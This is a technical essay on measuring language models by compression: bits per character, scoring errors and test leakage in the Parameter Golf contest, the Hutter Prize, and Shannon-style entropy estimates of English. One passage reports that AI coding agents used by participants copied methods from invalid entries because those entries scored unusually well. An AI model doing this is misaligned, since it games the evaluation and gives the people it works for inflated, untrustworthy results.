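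Other entries used probabilities that added up to more than 1. They combined a neural network with PPM-D, an older compression method that predicts each byte from counts of what followed the last few bytes. The network gave probabilities to tokens and PPM-D to bytes, so the entrants converted the token probabilities to byte probabilities. For a token of n bytes with probability p, they gave each byte a probability of p to the power of 1/n. Multiplying these together gives p again, so the error is easy to miss.

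The error appears when several tokens start with the same byte. *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution* (leon2k2k2k, 2026) gives an example with three tokens. Two are two bytes long, start with "a" and have a probability of 0.25 each. The third is the single byte "b", with a probability of 0.5. The conversion gives "a" a probability of √0.25 + √0.25 = 1 and "b" a probability of 0.5. These add up to 1.5, and no encoder can fit slices with a total width of 1.5 into an interval of width 1.

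A correct conversion adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that start with a given byte. This assigns the network's surprisal to the bytes that are hard to predict. The table shows the surprisal in nats under both conversions for one token, a space followed by "today".

| Byte | Even split | Even split, blended with PPM-D | Correct conversion | Correct conversion, blended with PPM-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
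| space | 1.476 | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| t | 1.476 | 1.514 | 1.519 | 1.554 |
| o | 1.476 | 1.513 | 2.388 | 2.333 |
| d | 1.476 | 1.580 | 4.939 | 5.006 |
| a | 1.476 | 0.103 | 0.000 | 0.061 |
| y | 1.476 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.054 |
| Total | 8.854 | 4.860 | 8.854 | 9.022 |

The network had already given the space, the "a" and the "y" probabilities close to 1. The even split overstated the surprisal of these bytes, so PPM-D appeared to reduce it. Over the full test, the network alone scored 1.083 BPB. Adding PPM-D appeared to lower this to 1.032, but with the correct conversion the score rose to 1.121, which means PPM-D had made the predictions worse.

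Another error was in the byte count. andrewbaggio1 (2026), also a participant, recalculated an entry with a reported score of 0.9485 BPB and found that it had counted too many bytes per token. The corrected score was 1.1289. A real compressed file would also have exposed this mistake, since anyone can look up the sizes of two files. Under the contest's rules, as given in Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, this kind of bug could lead to disqualification.

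During the contest, participants agreed on four conditions for a valid score:

- The probability of a token depends only on the tokens before it.
- The probabilities of all possible tokens add up to exactly 1.
- A model may train on a piece of test text only after the program has scored it.
- The program scores each token once.

A working decoder would have enforced all four automatically. Without one, invalid methods spread. OpenAI reports that most participants used AI coding agents, which sometimes copied ideas from invalid entries because those entries scored unusually well.

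These errors also affect what we can learn from the contest. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the 429 entries that scored below 1.10 BPB and found a large advantage for only one technique, n-gram backoff, which uses counts for shorter contexts when it has none for a long one. Entries that used it scored 0.080 BPB lower than the rest. Entries with PPM mixtures scored about 0.03 lower. But only 61 scores in the data came from OpenAI's verified leaderboard, and participants reported most of the others themselves. Paudel and Sheshappanavar removed scores below 0.9, but this would not have excluded the PPM-D entries that leon2k2k2k examined, which reported scores between 0.90 and 1.014. The apparent gain for PPM mixtures is therefore doubtful, and the one for n-gram backoff needs a controlled test.

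### Memorization

Decoding a file correctly doesn't show whether the model has memorized the test text. A model that has memorized it gives every character a probability close to 1. The decoder has a copy of the same model, so it can reconstruct the text perfectly from a tiny file, because most of the information is in the model.

One guard is to test on text that the model has not seen, but this can fail by accident. On the last day of Parameter Golf, several entries appeared with scores as low as 1.043, when the best valid score was 1.0576. According to leon2k2k2k's account, many participants had copied a script that started the training data at document 10,000, although the test set ran from document 0 to 49,999, so their models had trained on 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents. Most did not know this, because they had inherited the script from earlier entries.

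The benefit was only about 0.015 BPB, probably because the models were so small. The test set has about 151 million bytes, according to a run logged under leon2k2k2k's report. At a little over 1 BPB, the leaked four-fifths would compress to about 16 megabytes, which was the limit for an entire submission. A model of that size has no room to store the test text alongside everything else it has learned, though a much larger one might.

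The other guard is to add the size of the model to the size of the compressed text. A memorized text then saves nothing, since the bits that disappear from the file reappear in the model. Consider a network that scores 1.06 BPC on enwik8. If that rate held throughout the file, the compressed text would take

100,000,000 × 1.06 ÷ 8 = 13,250,000 bytes

or about 13 megabytes. Suppose the network has 40 million weights, each stored in two bytes. It takes up 80 megabytes, so the total is 93 megabytes, hardly less than the original 100. Storing each weight in one byte brings the total down to 53 megabytes. The common program gzip, which has no neural network at all, compresses enwik8 to 36.

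The network can still be a good model of English. Its size is fixed, so counting it adds a lot per byte on a text as short as enwik8 and almost nothing on a very long one. An 80-megabyte network adds 6.4 bits per byte on enwik8, 0.64 on a text ten times as long and 0.0064 on a text of 100 gigabytes.

### Large language models as compressors

Counting the model's own size matters most for large language models. Delétang and colleagues tested such models as general-purpose compressors and reported two rates. The raw rate is the compressed size divided by the original size, and the adjusted rate adds the model's size to the compressed size before dividing.

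The raw and adjusted rates can lead to opposite conclusions. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes. Suppose it compresses enwik9, the one-gigabyte version of the Wikipedia file, to 100 megabytes. The raw rate is 10%, which would beat every program in the contests below. The adjusted rate is 1,410%, because the model and the compressed file together are about fourteen times the size of the original. The model would have to compress about 1.4 terabytes of text for its own size to be only 1% of the text's.

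Someone sending a single file to a person who doesn't have the model needs the adjusted rate. If both sides already have the model, or if a researcher only wants to know how well it predicts, the raw rate is more useful, provided the text is new to the model. This is a concern with enwik9, because a model trained on Wikipedia has probably seen much of it.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that large models combined with arithmetic coding have achieved strong results both offline, where the trained model's weights stay fixed, and online, where the model learns from the text as it compresses it. In both settings, compression depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts the text. Some systems from 2025 reduce the fixed overhead by using small transformers trained on large amounts of data, and others use recurrent networks for speed.

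### Learning while encoding

Online compression, also called prequential coding, uses a neural network to compress a text without sending the network's weights. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes the procedure for both the sender and the receiver.

1. The encoder puts the training code into the file and sets the network's weights to their starting values.
2. It encodes the first batch of text with these untrained weights.
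3. It trains the network on this batch for one step, which changes the weights.
4. It encodes the next batch with the new weights, trains on it, and continues in this way to the end.

The decoder takes the training code from the file and starts from the same weights as the encoder. It decodes the first batch, then trains on it in exactly the same way, which gives it the weights it needs to decode the second. The encoder's and decoder's networks stay identical even though the file contains no weights.

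This resembles dynamic evaluation, except that the network starts untrained. Each batch is unseen text when the network encodes it, so the whole file works as a test set. Memorizing text saves bits only when a later passage repeats something in it.

The final size depends on both how fast the network learns and how good it eventually becomes. Suppose a network needs 2 bits per character for the first 10 million characters and 1.2 for the other 90 million. The file takes 20 + 108 = 128 million bits, an average of 1.28 BPC. If the text were a billion characters long and the network still settled at 1.2, the average would be 1.208. An ordinary test score would be 1.2 in both cases, because it leaves out the extra bits used while the network was learning.

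### The compression contests

Two long-running contests count everything the decoder needs. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the size of compressed enwik9 plus the size of the decompression program. It has no prize and sets no limits on time or memory. These are some of its results as of March 2026, with bits per byte calculated from the totals.

| Program | Main method | enwik8, compressed text only (bytes) | enwik9 plus decompressor (bytes) | Bits per byte, enwik9 |
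|---|---|---|---|---|
| nncp v3.2 | transformer | 14,915,298 | 107,261,318 | 0.858 |
| cmix v21 | context mixing | 14,623,723 | 108,244,767 | 0.866 |
| fx2-cmix | context mixing | not listed | 110,351,665 | 0.883 |
| tensorflow-compress v4 | LSTM | 15,905,037 | 113,597,696 | 0.909 |
| gzip 1.3.5 | repeated strings | 36,445,248 | 322,630,796 | 2.581 |

The leader, nncp, trains a transformer as it reads the file. Its decompressor is only 629 kilobytes because it does not include the trained weights. It repeats the training instead, so decompression takes almost as long as compression, about 2.8 days each way. Context mixing programs such as cmix combine the predictions of many smaller models and adjust the weight of each one as they go.

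On enwik8 the top two switch places, and cmix produces the smaller file. We would expect this if the transformer needs more text before it predicts well. The extra bits from its poor early predictions add less per character in a longer file, as in the calculation above.

The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter has funded since 2006, pays people who improve its compression record. Its website, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, gives the reason: "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers." The contest began with enwik8. Between 2006 and 2017 the record, which includes the size of the decompressor, fell from 18.3 to 15.3 megabytes, or from 1.47 to 1.22 bits per character. The contest moved to enwik9 in 2020.

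As of April 2026, the record was 110,793,128 bytes. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with fx2-cmix, which improved on the previous record by 1.59% and earned them €7,950. A new winner has to improve on it by at least 1%, using no more than 50 hours and 10 gigabytes of memory. The memory limit excludes cmix, which needs about 31 gigabytes. The record is slightly larger than the figure for the same program in Mahoney's table, probably because the prize also counts the size of the compressor. A reader comment on Slashdot gives the rule as compressor size plus archive size.

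Counting the program this way limits how much prior knowledge an entrant can build in. *cmix-obias*, a more recent submission based on fx2-cmix, includes a small neural network trained in advance. Its weights take up 23,002 bytes, so including them helps only if they shrink the compressed text by more than that.

Under this rule, people can still tailor a program to one file. Everyone has had the same public copy of enwik9 for years, and an entrant can keep any change that happens to compress it further. Fraser suspects that recent entries are overfit to the file, meaning they exploit features that other texts do not share, although he sees no sign of this in the older program PAQ8. To find out whether a program with a very small total on enwik9 has learned anything more general about English, we would have to run it on a different text.

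## Which scores are good: baselines, records and the entropy of English

A BPC score means little without others to compare it with. For text made of 26 letters and a space, the baseline is log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, the score of a model that gives every symbol the same probability. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used published tables of letter and word frequencies to calculate lower figures.

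Letter frequencies alone bring the figure down to 4.03 bits. Knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.32, and knowing the previous two to about 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer runs of letters, so he turned to whole words. He assumed that the nth most common word has a probability of 0.1/n, which roughly fits English, and stopped at the 8,727th word, where the probabilities add up to 1. This gives an entropy of 11.82 bits per word. With an average word of 4.5 letters plus a space, Shannon calculated 2.14 bits per character.

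General-purpose compressors, which look for repeated strings and start with no information about English, get similar scores. Gzip's file size for enwik8 in Mahoney's benchmark works out to 2.92 bits per byte. *StateSMix* (2026) gives 1.989 for xz, a stronger program of the same kind. On only the first megabyte of the file, xz needs 2.326, because it has less earlier text in which to find repetitions.

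In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) got well below 2 bits per character with a word trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. They estimated its probabilities from 583 million words of news, parliamentary debates, office mail and other text, and tested it on the Brown Corpus, 5.96 million characters of prose from 500 documents printed in 1961. To turn a model of words into a model of characters, they split the prediction into four parts and added up the bits.

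| What the model has to predict | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Which word or punctuation mark comes next | 1.61 |
| The spelling of words missing from its vocabulary | 0.08 |
| Capital letters | 0.04 |
| Spacing | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.75 |

Brown and colleagues wrote that, linguistically, the trigram idea "seems almost moronic", since it ignores meaning and most of grammar. Their trigram model still used less than half as many bits per character as the Unix program compress, which used 4.43 on the same corpus.

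Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, list earlier neural-network scores on text8, starting at 1.43 for an LSTM from 2016. The multiplicative LSTM, a variant whose recurrent weights depend on the current character, reached 1.27 the same year. Their own transformer scored 1.13. Large token models score lower still. Vieira and colleagues measured 0.53 bits per byte for Llama-3.1-8B on a short Wikipedia sample.

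The table lists these scores in order. PPM is the count-based family of compressors that includes PPM-D. Scores on bytes are in bits per byte.

| Score | Method | Text | Symbols | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | all symbols equally likely | any | 27 | |
| 4.46 | Huffman code (short codes for common characters) | Brown Corpus | 95 | 1992 |
| 4.43 | compress | Brown Corpus | 95 | 1992 |
| 4.03 | letter frequencies | frequency tables | 27 | 1951 |
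| 3.32 | letter frequencies given one previous letter | frequency tables | 27 | 1951 |
| 2.40 | PPM, no training | last chapter of a biography | 27 | 1996 |
| 2.14 | word frequencies | frequency tables | 27 | 1951 |
| 1.99 | xz | enwik8 | bytes | 2026 |
| 1.75 | word trigram model | Brown Corpus | 95 | 1992 |
| 1.49 | PPM, trained on the same author | last chapter of a biography | 27 | 1996 |
| 1.43 | LSTM | text8 | 27 | 2016 |
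| 1.27 | multiplicative LSTM | text8 | 27 | 2016 |
| 1.19 | multiplicative LSTM, dynamic evaluation | text8 | 27 | 2017 |
| 1.13 | 64-layer transformer | text8 | 27 | 2018 |
| 1.06 | 64-layer transformer | enwik8 | bytes | 2018 |
| 0.53 | Llama-3.1-8B, summed over tokenizations | 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia | bytes | 2025 |

### Rows that do not compare

Only scores on the same text can be compared directly. The Huffman code and Shannon's letter frequencies both use only how common each character is, but their scores differ by 0.43 bits, mainly because the Brown Corpus has capitals, digits and punctuation. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) found that converting a text to 27 symbols improved compression by about 10%.

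BPC depends on the choice of text, even when the alphabet is the same. Teahan and Cleary ran one untrained PPM program on several texts in 27 symbols. It scored 1.57 BPC on the King James Bible, 1.66 on the novels of Jane Austen and 1.94 on the Brown Corpus. The gap between the Bible and the Brown Corpus is larger than the gap between the 2016 LSTM and the 2018 transformer on text8.

The training text also makes a large difference to the score. The two PPM rows in the table are for the last chapter of *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. Without training, the program used 2.40 bits per character. Training it on the rest of the book and the five later volumes in the series lowered this to 1.60, and replacing common letter pairs with single symbols lowered it further to 1.49. A model trained on Wikipedia doesn't have the advantage of six million characters by the same author.

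A model can score differently even on two parts of the same file. Al-Rfou and colleagues' transformer scored 1.13 on the test part of text8 but 1.06 on the validation part, although each has five million characters from the same source. They chose the version of the network that did best on the validation part, but this probably explains little of the 0.07 gap, since increasing the network from 12 layers to 64 had improved the test score by only 0.05.

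### How well people predict

Before computers had good language models, Shannon used people as predictors. He showed a subject part of an unfamiliar passage, had them guess the next letter until they got it right, and recorded the number of guesses. In one run of 102 symbols, the subject was right on the first guess 79 times and needed more than five guesses only eight times.

The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text. An exact copy of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use the list to recover every letter. But most of the numbers are 1, so the list is much easier to compress. If qᵢ is the share of letters that the subject gets on guess i, the entropy per letter lies between two bounds:

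Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

An invented example shows why there are two bounds. Suppose a subject gets 80% of the letters on the first guess, 10% on the second and 10% on the third. This could happen with a text where every position has three possible letters with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. It could also happen with a text where 70% of positions have only one possible letter and the other 30% have three equally likely ones, which gives an entropy of 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits. The guess numbers are the same for both texts because a guess shows which letter the subject thinks most likely but not how confident the subject is. The formulas give 0.48 as the lower bound and 0.92 as the upper bound.

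Shannon took 100 samples from *Jefferson the Virginian* and had a subject guess the next letter with the help of frequency tables and a dictionary. The first guess was right 60% of the time with 14 letters known and 80% of the time in a further test with 100 letters known. The further test put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The sampling error is large enough that Shannon's upper bound rises from 1.7 to 2.1 bits between 13 and 14 known letters, although more context cannot raise the true entropy.

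Shannon's upper bound holds for any guesser, but he proved the lower bound only for a subject who always guesses in the best order. He argued from rough calculations that the lower bound was low enough to allow for human mistakes. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* narrows the range by having a language model play the guessing game, and concludes that the entropy of written English is probably below 1.0 or 1.1 BPC. The model handled letters but not words, so this estimate depends on an assumption about how its results carry over to real prediction.

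### Bets instead of guesses

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, asked subjects to bet, which does measure confidence. Before each letter, a subject divides all of their capital among the 27 symbols. The stake on the correct symbol pays 27 for 1, and the subject loses the rest. If bᵢ is the share of capital placed on the correct symbol at step i, a subject who starts with 1 unit has this much after n letters:

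Sₙ = 27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

The best long-run strategy is to bet in proportion to the probabilities, so the shares can stand in for the subject's probabilities. Taking logarithms then gives the average surprisal:

BPC = log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂ Sₙ

Someone who always spreads the money evenly keeps the same capital and scores 4.75 bits per character. Someone who scores 1.29 over 75 letters multiplies their capital by about 10⁷⁸.

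Cover and King had twelve Stanford students and professors bet on 75 characters of *Jefferson the Virginian*. The subjects could read the book up to that passage, and they spent an average of five hours each on the task. Teahan and Cleary later tried PPM on the same passage. After that, Ben Krause tested the multiplicative LSTM, which he had helped develop. He had trained the network on text8 and also gave it the book up to the passage.

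| Predictor | BPC on the 75 characters |
|---|---|
| PPM, trained on the same author | 1.73 |
| Average subject | 1.59 |
| Multiplicative LSTM, fixed weights | 1.44 |
| Multiplicative LSTM, dynamic evaluation | 1.31 |
| Best subject | 1.29 |
| Twelve subjects combined | 1.25 |

The combined score comes from a weighted average of the subjects' bets. It beats the best individual score because when one subject thought the correct letter unlikely, another had often bet more on it.

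Cover and King also give a figure of 1.34 bits per character, calculated from the average return of the twelve subjects. Nearly all of that average comes from the best subject, whose winnings were much larger than the others'. Dividing those winnings by twelve adds log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits, over 75 characters. That is 0.05 bits per character, which raises the best subject's estimate from 1.29 to 1.34.

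Krause's network clearly did better than the average subject. Its difference from the best subject is too small to mean much, since 0.02 bits per character over 75 characters is only 1.5 bits, which is what giving a single letter a probability of 0.35 instead of 1 would add. The people also had the advantage of a lifetime of reading and hours to think, while the network had exact statistics and did not get tired. Later networks have better scores on text8, which suggests that they would beat the best subject too. Repeating the test with a large model would be difficult, because Cover and King printed the passage in their paper and it may be in the model's training data.

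### text8 and enwik8 since 2018

The scores of 1.13 on text8 and 1.06 on enwik8 were records when Al-Rfou and colleagues published them. Their network had 235 million weights, more than twice the number of characters it trained on. It carried no state from one prediction to the next and processed a fresh window of 512 characters each time. Much of its success depended on training it to predict every character in each window. When they trained it to predict only the last one, its validation score on text8 worsened from 1.06 to 2.48.

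Researchers still use both files, but mostly to compare new designs under similar conditions. *Breaking Quadratic Barriers* (2025) reports 1.04 BPC on enwik8 for a network without attention, the weighted mixing that transformers use. It compares this with a typical range of 1.05 to 1.06 for strong transformers, so the result does not establish a record. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tests networks that use only some of their parts for each input on enwik8, with BPC as the main measure.

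Researchers now also use text8 to compare diffusion models, which start from a corrupted passage and restore it over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models* (2026) lists upper bounds of 1.24 to 1.45 for five earlier models and a score of 1.424 for the best of its own. The earlier scores are upper bounds because the usual calculation for diffusion models gives only a limit on their surprisal. Most of these scores are close to the 1.43 of the LSTM from 2016. A score of 1.40 can therefore be good for a diffusion model but poor for a transformer that predicts one character at a time.

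Large language models have made records on these files harder to interpret. Researchers who use the standard split all train on the same 90 million characters, but training data drawn from much of the web probably includes the test part too.

### Why every score is an upper bound

A model's errors can only add bits to the entropy of the source, so a score on a long unseen text sets an upper bound on the entropy rate. Brown and colleagues note that the model must not depend on the test text in any way. They could have lowered their score by allowing only the characters that occur in their test text, the Brown Corpus, but the score would not have been a valid bound.

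The size of the remaining gap is unknown, and building a better model cannot prove that it has closed. For example, an ordinary compressor finds no pattern in the decimal digits of π and needs log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, per digit. Yet a short program can print them all, so a predictor that recognised them would need almost no bits. Proving that no predictor could score below some level on English would require knowing the true probabilities.

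Shannon's 0.6 is therefore not a floor. Teahan and Cleary report Cover and King's objection that it is a "lower bound to an upper bound", since it describes how people guess. Llama-3.1-8B has scored below it, although on a different text that may have been in its training data. Cover and King also pointed out that English comes from many sources, each with its own entropy. The differences between the Bible, Austen and the Brown Corpus suggest that a single figure for "the entropy of English" would have to be an average over a chosen mixture of sources.

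### How the score falls with context

The entropy rate is a limit as context grows without bound, so the search for the lowest possible score involves looking at how a model's score changes as it sees more of the preceding text. Al-Rfou and colleagues measured this for their transformer on text8.

| Characters of context | BPC on the test text |
|---|---|
| 32 | 1.34 |
| 64 | 1.26 |
| 128 | 1.20 |
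| 256 | 1.16 |
| 512 | 1.13 |

Each doubling of the window saves less than the one before, and a window of 1,024 characters brought no further improvement. Shannon thought the curve for human guessers levelled off at around 100 letters. Wolfgang Hilberg argued in 1990 that Shannon's data fitted a different curve, in which the entropy falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of characters known. Quadrupling the context would then halve the entropy, and the entropy rate would be zero.

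Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, followed the curve to about 10,000 characters. They measured the average surprisal at each distance from the start of a text, using three published language models and one they trained themselves. On C4, a large collection of web pages, the score was still falling slowly at the greatest distance. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost exactly. The levelling off at 512 characters in the earlier study therefore probably came from that network or its training, since text further back still helped with prediction.

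The decline comes from two changes of about equal size. Most tokens become slightly easier to predict as the context grows, and a growing share become almost certain. Scheibner and colleagues call the second change "emergent certainty". It appears only with long contexts, so spelling and grammar don't seem to cause it.

In the model that Scheibner and colleagues trained, predictions from short contexts soon reached nearly their final quality, while predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly. This suggests that a network learns to use distant text only gradually. A model whose training stopped early could therefore have a respectable average score and still make little use of distant text.

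The upper bound could fall even if the true entropy does not, because the models might make larger errors when they have little context. The four models do disagree below 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues checked the text without a model by counting how often pairs of characters occur at a given distance. In C4, knowing one character still gave a little information about another thousands of characters away, and a tenfold increase in distance reduced this information by only about a quarter. Distant characters are therefore correlated, but a shared topic could produce the same correlation without any direct link between them.

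Scheibner and colleagues consider this possibility. If topic and style were the only long-range influences, the score should level off once the model has identified them. They see no plateau on C4, so the uncertainty remaining within a known topic would have to be less than half a bit per character. Poetry seems to reach a plateau, at a higher score than the web pages or Wikipedia. They cannot tell whether this is a property of poems or a result of the models' training data.

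They also compared the models' surprisal with their uncertainty, the entropy of the probabilities each model gave before seeing the next token. The two averages agreed closely for three of the models. This would happen if the models had the true probabilities, but it can also happen when the probabilities are wrong. For example, if a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, a model that always gives each side a probability of 1/2 has an uncertainty and a surprisal of 1 bit, although the true entropy is zero.

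The curve looks quite different for a model that has not been trained on human language. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes one trained only on artificial sequences. As it reads Wikipedia in one of six languages, its score falls from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. The model has to pick up spelling and vocabulary from the context as well as the topic, so much of the decline reflects learning the language. The scores can't be used to rank the six languages, because a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

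### Models of the curve

Three papers from 2026 try to explain the curve's shape. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, start from the number of bits that extra context saves. They score the same 32 tokens several times, each time with more of the preceding text, so differences in the difficulty of the passage cancel out. If language has the same kind of structure at every scale, multiplying all distances by some factor should multiply every saving by a constant. They show that the entropy at context length C then has to follow a power law:

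h(C) = h∞ + K × C^(−η)

Here h∞ is the entropy rate, K sets the size of the effect, and η (eta) sets how fast the savings shrink. Lufkin and colleagues report that long documents fit this pattern with η above zero. Suppose η is 0.5 and going from 1,000 to 2,000 bytes saves 0.01 bits. The next doubling saves 0.007, the one after that 0.005, and all later doublings combined about 0.012. The curve keeps falling, but it approaches h∞. Hilberg's proposal is the special case where η is 0.5 and h∞ is zero. The method cannot test whether h∞ is zero, because h∞ cancels out when one entropy is subtracted from another.

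De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, tries to use grammar to explain why entropy falls with context. He studies large collections of random grammars, in which each rule replaces a hidden symbol with either two more hidden symbols or a visible one. Applying the rules repeatedly builds a tree like a sentence diagram. Two visible symbols that are far apart in the text can come from the same branch higher up, so one can carry information about the other. De Giuli finds that typical grammars of this kind reproduce the fall in entropy "under mild modelling assumptions", along with known regularities in how often words occur. Because the rules are random, we may not learn much about English grammar in particular from the shape of the entropy curve.

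Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) try to predict the entropy rate in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*. They asked a language model to divide stories into a few coherent parts, then divide those parts again, down to single tokens. The sizes of the parts resembled those from a random process that splits each part into at most K pieces. K = 4 was the best fit for a random sample of 50 stories from Reddit. With K = 4, the random process has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the average surprisal of 2.56 that a large Llama model had on 925 stories from the same collection. At three to four characters per token, both figures are about 0.9 to 1.2 BPC. The best-fitting K and the surprisal were both lower for children's stories and higher for poems.

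The close match is surprising because the tree records only where the text divides, not which words fill it. The match may also depend on using tokens as the smallest pieces. The predicted entropy per piece depends only on K, so it would still be 2.5 nats if the division continued down to single characters and K stayed at 4, whereas the measured surprisal of a character is well under 1 nat.

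## Where in a text the bits are spent

BPC is an average over single characters, so a researcher can sort the characters of a test text into groups and see how much each group adds to the score:

BPC = Σ (group's share of the characters) × (group's average surprisal)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first letters of words make up 18% of a text and take 4 bits each, while all other characters take 1 bit on average. The score is 0.18 × 4 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.54 BPC, and the first letters account for 0.72 of it, or almost half. A model could improve to 1.44 either by predicting words better or by predicting their spelling better. The overall score would be the same either way, but the separate averages for first letters and other characters would depend on which had improved.

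### Surprisal within a word

*Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (2019) adds up a character-level LSTM's surprisals for the characters in each word, counting each space as part of the word before it. It then compares these totals with people's eye movements.

Most of a word's bits usually fall near its beginning. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?" as an example. The first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but "M" rules out most composers and makes the rest of "Mozart" easy. The same can happen over several words. In the paper's plot of a sentence that ends in "George R.R. Martin", the model's uncertainty is high for the "G" and the "e" and fairly low for everything after that.

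The peak can also come later in a word. In the earlier Parameter Golf example, the "d" of "today" was the hardest letter to predict, probably because the network predicted the word "to".

The surprisal of a letter depends on how much of the word the model has already seen, so high surprisal at the start of words does not by itself show that languages put most of their information there. When Pimentel, Cotterell and Roark (2021), in *Disambiguatory Signals are Stronger in Word-initial Positions*, trained LSTMs to read words from right to left, surprisal fell towards the beginning of the word. They illustrate the effect of reading direction with an artificial language in which every word repeats its first half, such as "foofoo" and "barbar". Either half identifies the word equally well, but a model reading from the left needs almost no bits for the second.

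Pimentel and colleagues then measured the surprisal of each letter or sound given all the others in the word, which removes the effect of reading direction. Beginnings still had higher surprisal than endings in 82 of the 151 languages. Words therefore tend to carry more information near the beginning, but much of the fall in a model's surprisal across a word happens because the model has more earlier letters to predict from.

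### Recurrent networks against n-gram models

Karpathy and colleagues wanted to know whether LSTMs predict well because they remember distant text. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs on *War and Peace* and on the Linux kernel. The networks had one to three layers and came in four sizes, from about 50,000 to 1.3 million parameters. Adding a second layer usually helped, but adding a third gave mixed results. LSTMs and GRUs did about equally well and generally beat the plain networks, with some exceptions at the smaller sizes.

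For comparison, they trained n-gram models with up to 20 characters of context. The table gives the scores in BPC, again assuming the published losses are in nats.

| Characters of context | *War and Peace* | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.58 |
| 7 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| 9 | 1.72 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 1.28 |
| Best recurrent network | 1.55 | 1.20 |

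The n-gram models stop improving on the novel at seven characters, because most longer sequences are too rare in 2.6 million characters of training text for their counts to help. The models keep improving on the kernel, probably because programmers reuse long strings of code.

The best recurrent network saves another 0.17 bits per character on the novel. Karpathy and colleagues treat this as only weak evidence that the network uses text more than 20 characters back, because the smoothing method in their n-gram models was designed for words. A network might also do better with the same 20 characters, since it can apply what it learned from one sequence to a similar one. They trained neural networks with a fixed window, but these overfitted. With six characters of context, the fixed-window network scored 1.91 on the novel, worse than the n-gram model's 1.74.

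### Line breaks and closing braces

For each character in the alphabet, Karpathy and colleagues averaged the probability that the LSTM and the 20-character n-gram model each gave that character when it was the correct next one. In the Linux kernel source code, the LSTM had its largest advantages on whitespace and brackets. In *War and Peace*, it did much better than the n-gram model on line breaks, which come about every 70 characters. Predicting a line break requires some record of the current line's length, which one of the LSTM's memory cells tracks.

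They examined the closing brace in more detail. In C, a pair of braces encloses a block of code, so the opening brace can be tens or hundreds of characters back. When it was at most 20 characters back, the LSTM gave the closing brace only slightly more probability than the n-gram model did. At greater distances, the opening brace is outside the n-gram model's context, and the average probability that model gave the closing brace stayed roughly constant. The LSTM's advantage grew until the distance reached about 60 characters, then slowly shrank.

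The LSTM must therefore retain something from before the last 20 characters, though not necessarily the brace itself. Programmers indent code inside braces, so the network could be tracking the indentation. The test also doesn't measure how many bits the LSTM saved. A closing brace with a probability near zero adds many bits to the total but barely changes an average of probabilities.

Karpathy and colleagues also followed the LSTM through its first three passes over the training text. At each stage, they compared its predictions with those of the fixed-window networks, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. The LSTM's predictions were at first closest to those of the network that sees one character, then to those of the networks that see two, three and four in turn. Scheibner and colleagues found the same order in their transformer.

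### Sorting the errors

Karpathy and colleagues also sorted the LSTM's errors on *War and Peace* by type. They counted a character as an error if the network gave it a probability below 0.5, which means a surprisal of more than 1 bit. Their best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on 330,000 test characters, or 42%.

These errors account for most of the score. At 1.56 BPC, the test text takes about 515,000 bits. The other 190,000 characters can take at most 1 bit each, so the errors must take at least 325,000 bits, or 63% of the total.

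Karpathy and colleagues classified the errors by applying a series of hypothetical corrections, which they call oracles. Each oracle removes all remaining errors of one type, as if someone had fixed that weakness in the model.

| Type of error, in order of removal | What the oracle removes | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Local | characters to which any n-gram model with 1 to 9 characters of context gives more than 0.5 | 18% |
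| Repeated strings | letters after the first in words that also appear in the recent text, up to 5,000 characters back | 6% |
| Rare words | errors in words that occur at most five times in the training text | 9% |
| Word starts | characters after a space, quotation mark or line break | 37% |
| Other | punctuation and errors without a clear pattern | 30% |

One example of a repeated string is "Mary" in the sentence "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him." If the LSTM failed to predict the letters of the first "Mary", it almost always failed on the second in nearly the same way. Dynamic evaluation helps with these repetitions.

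The large share of errors at word starts fits the pattern of surprisal within words. But even a better model could not avoid many of these errors. When several words could reasonably come next, a model with the true probabilities may still give the correct first letter a probability below 0.5.

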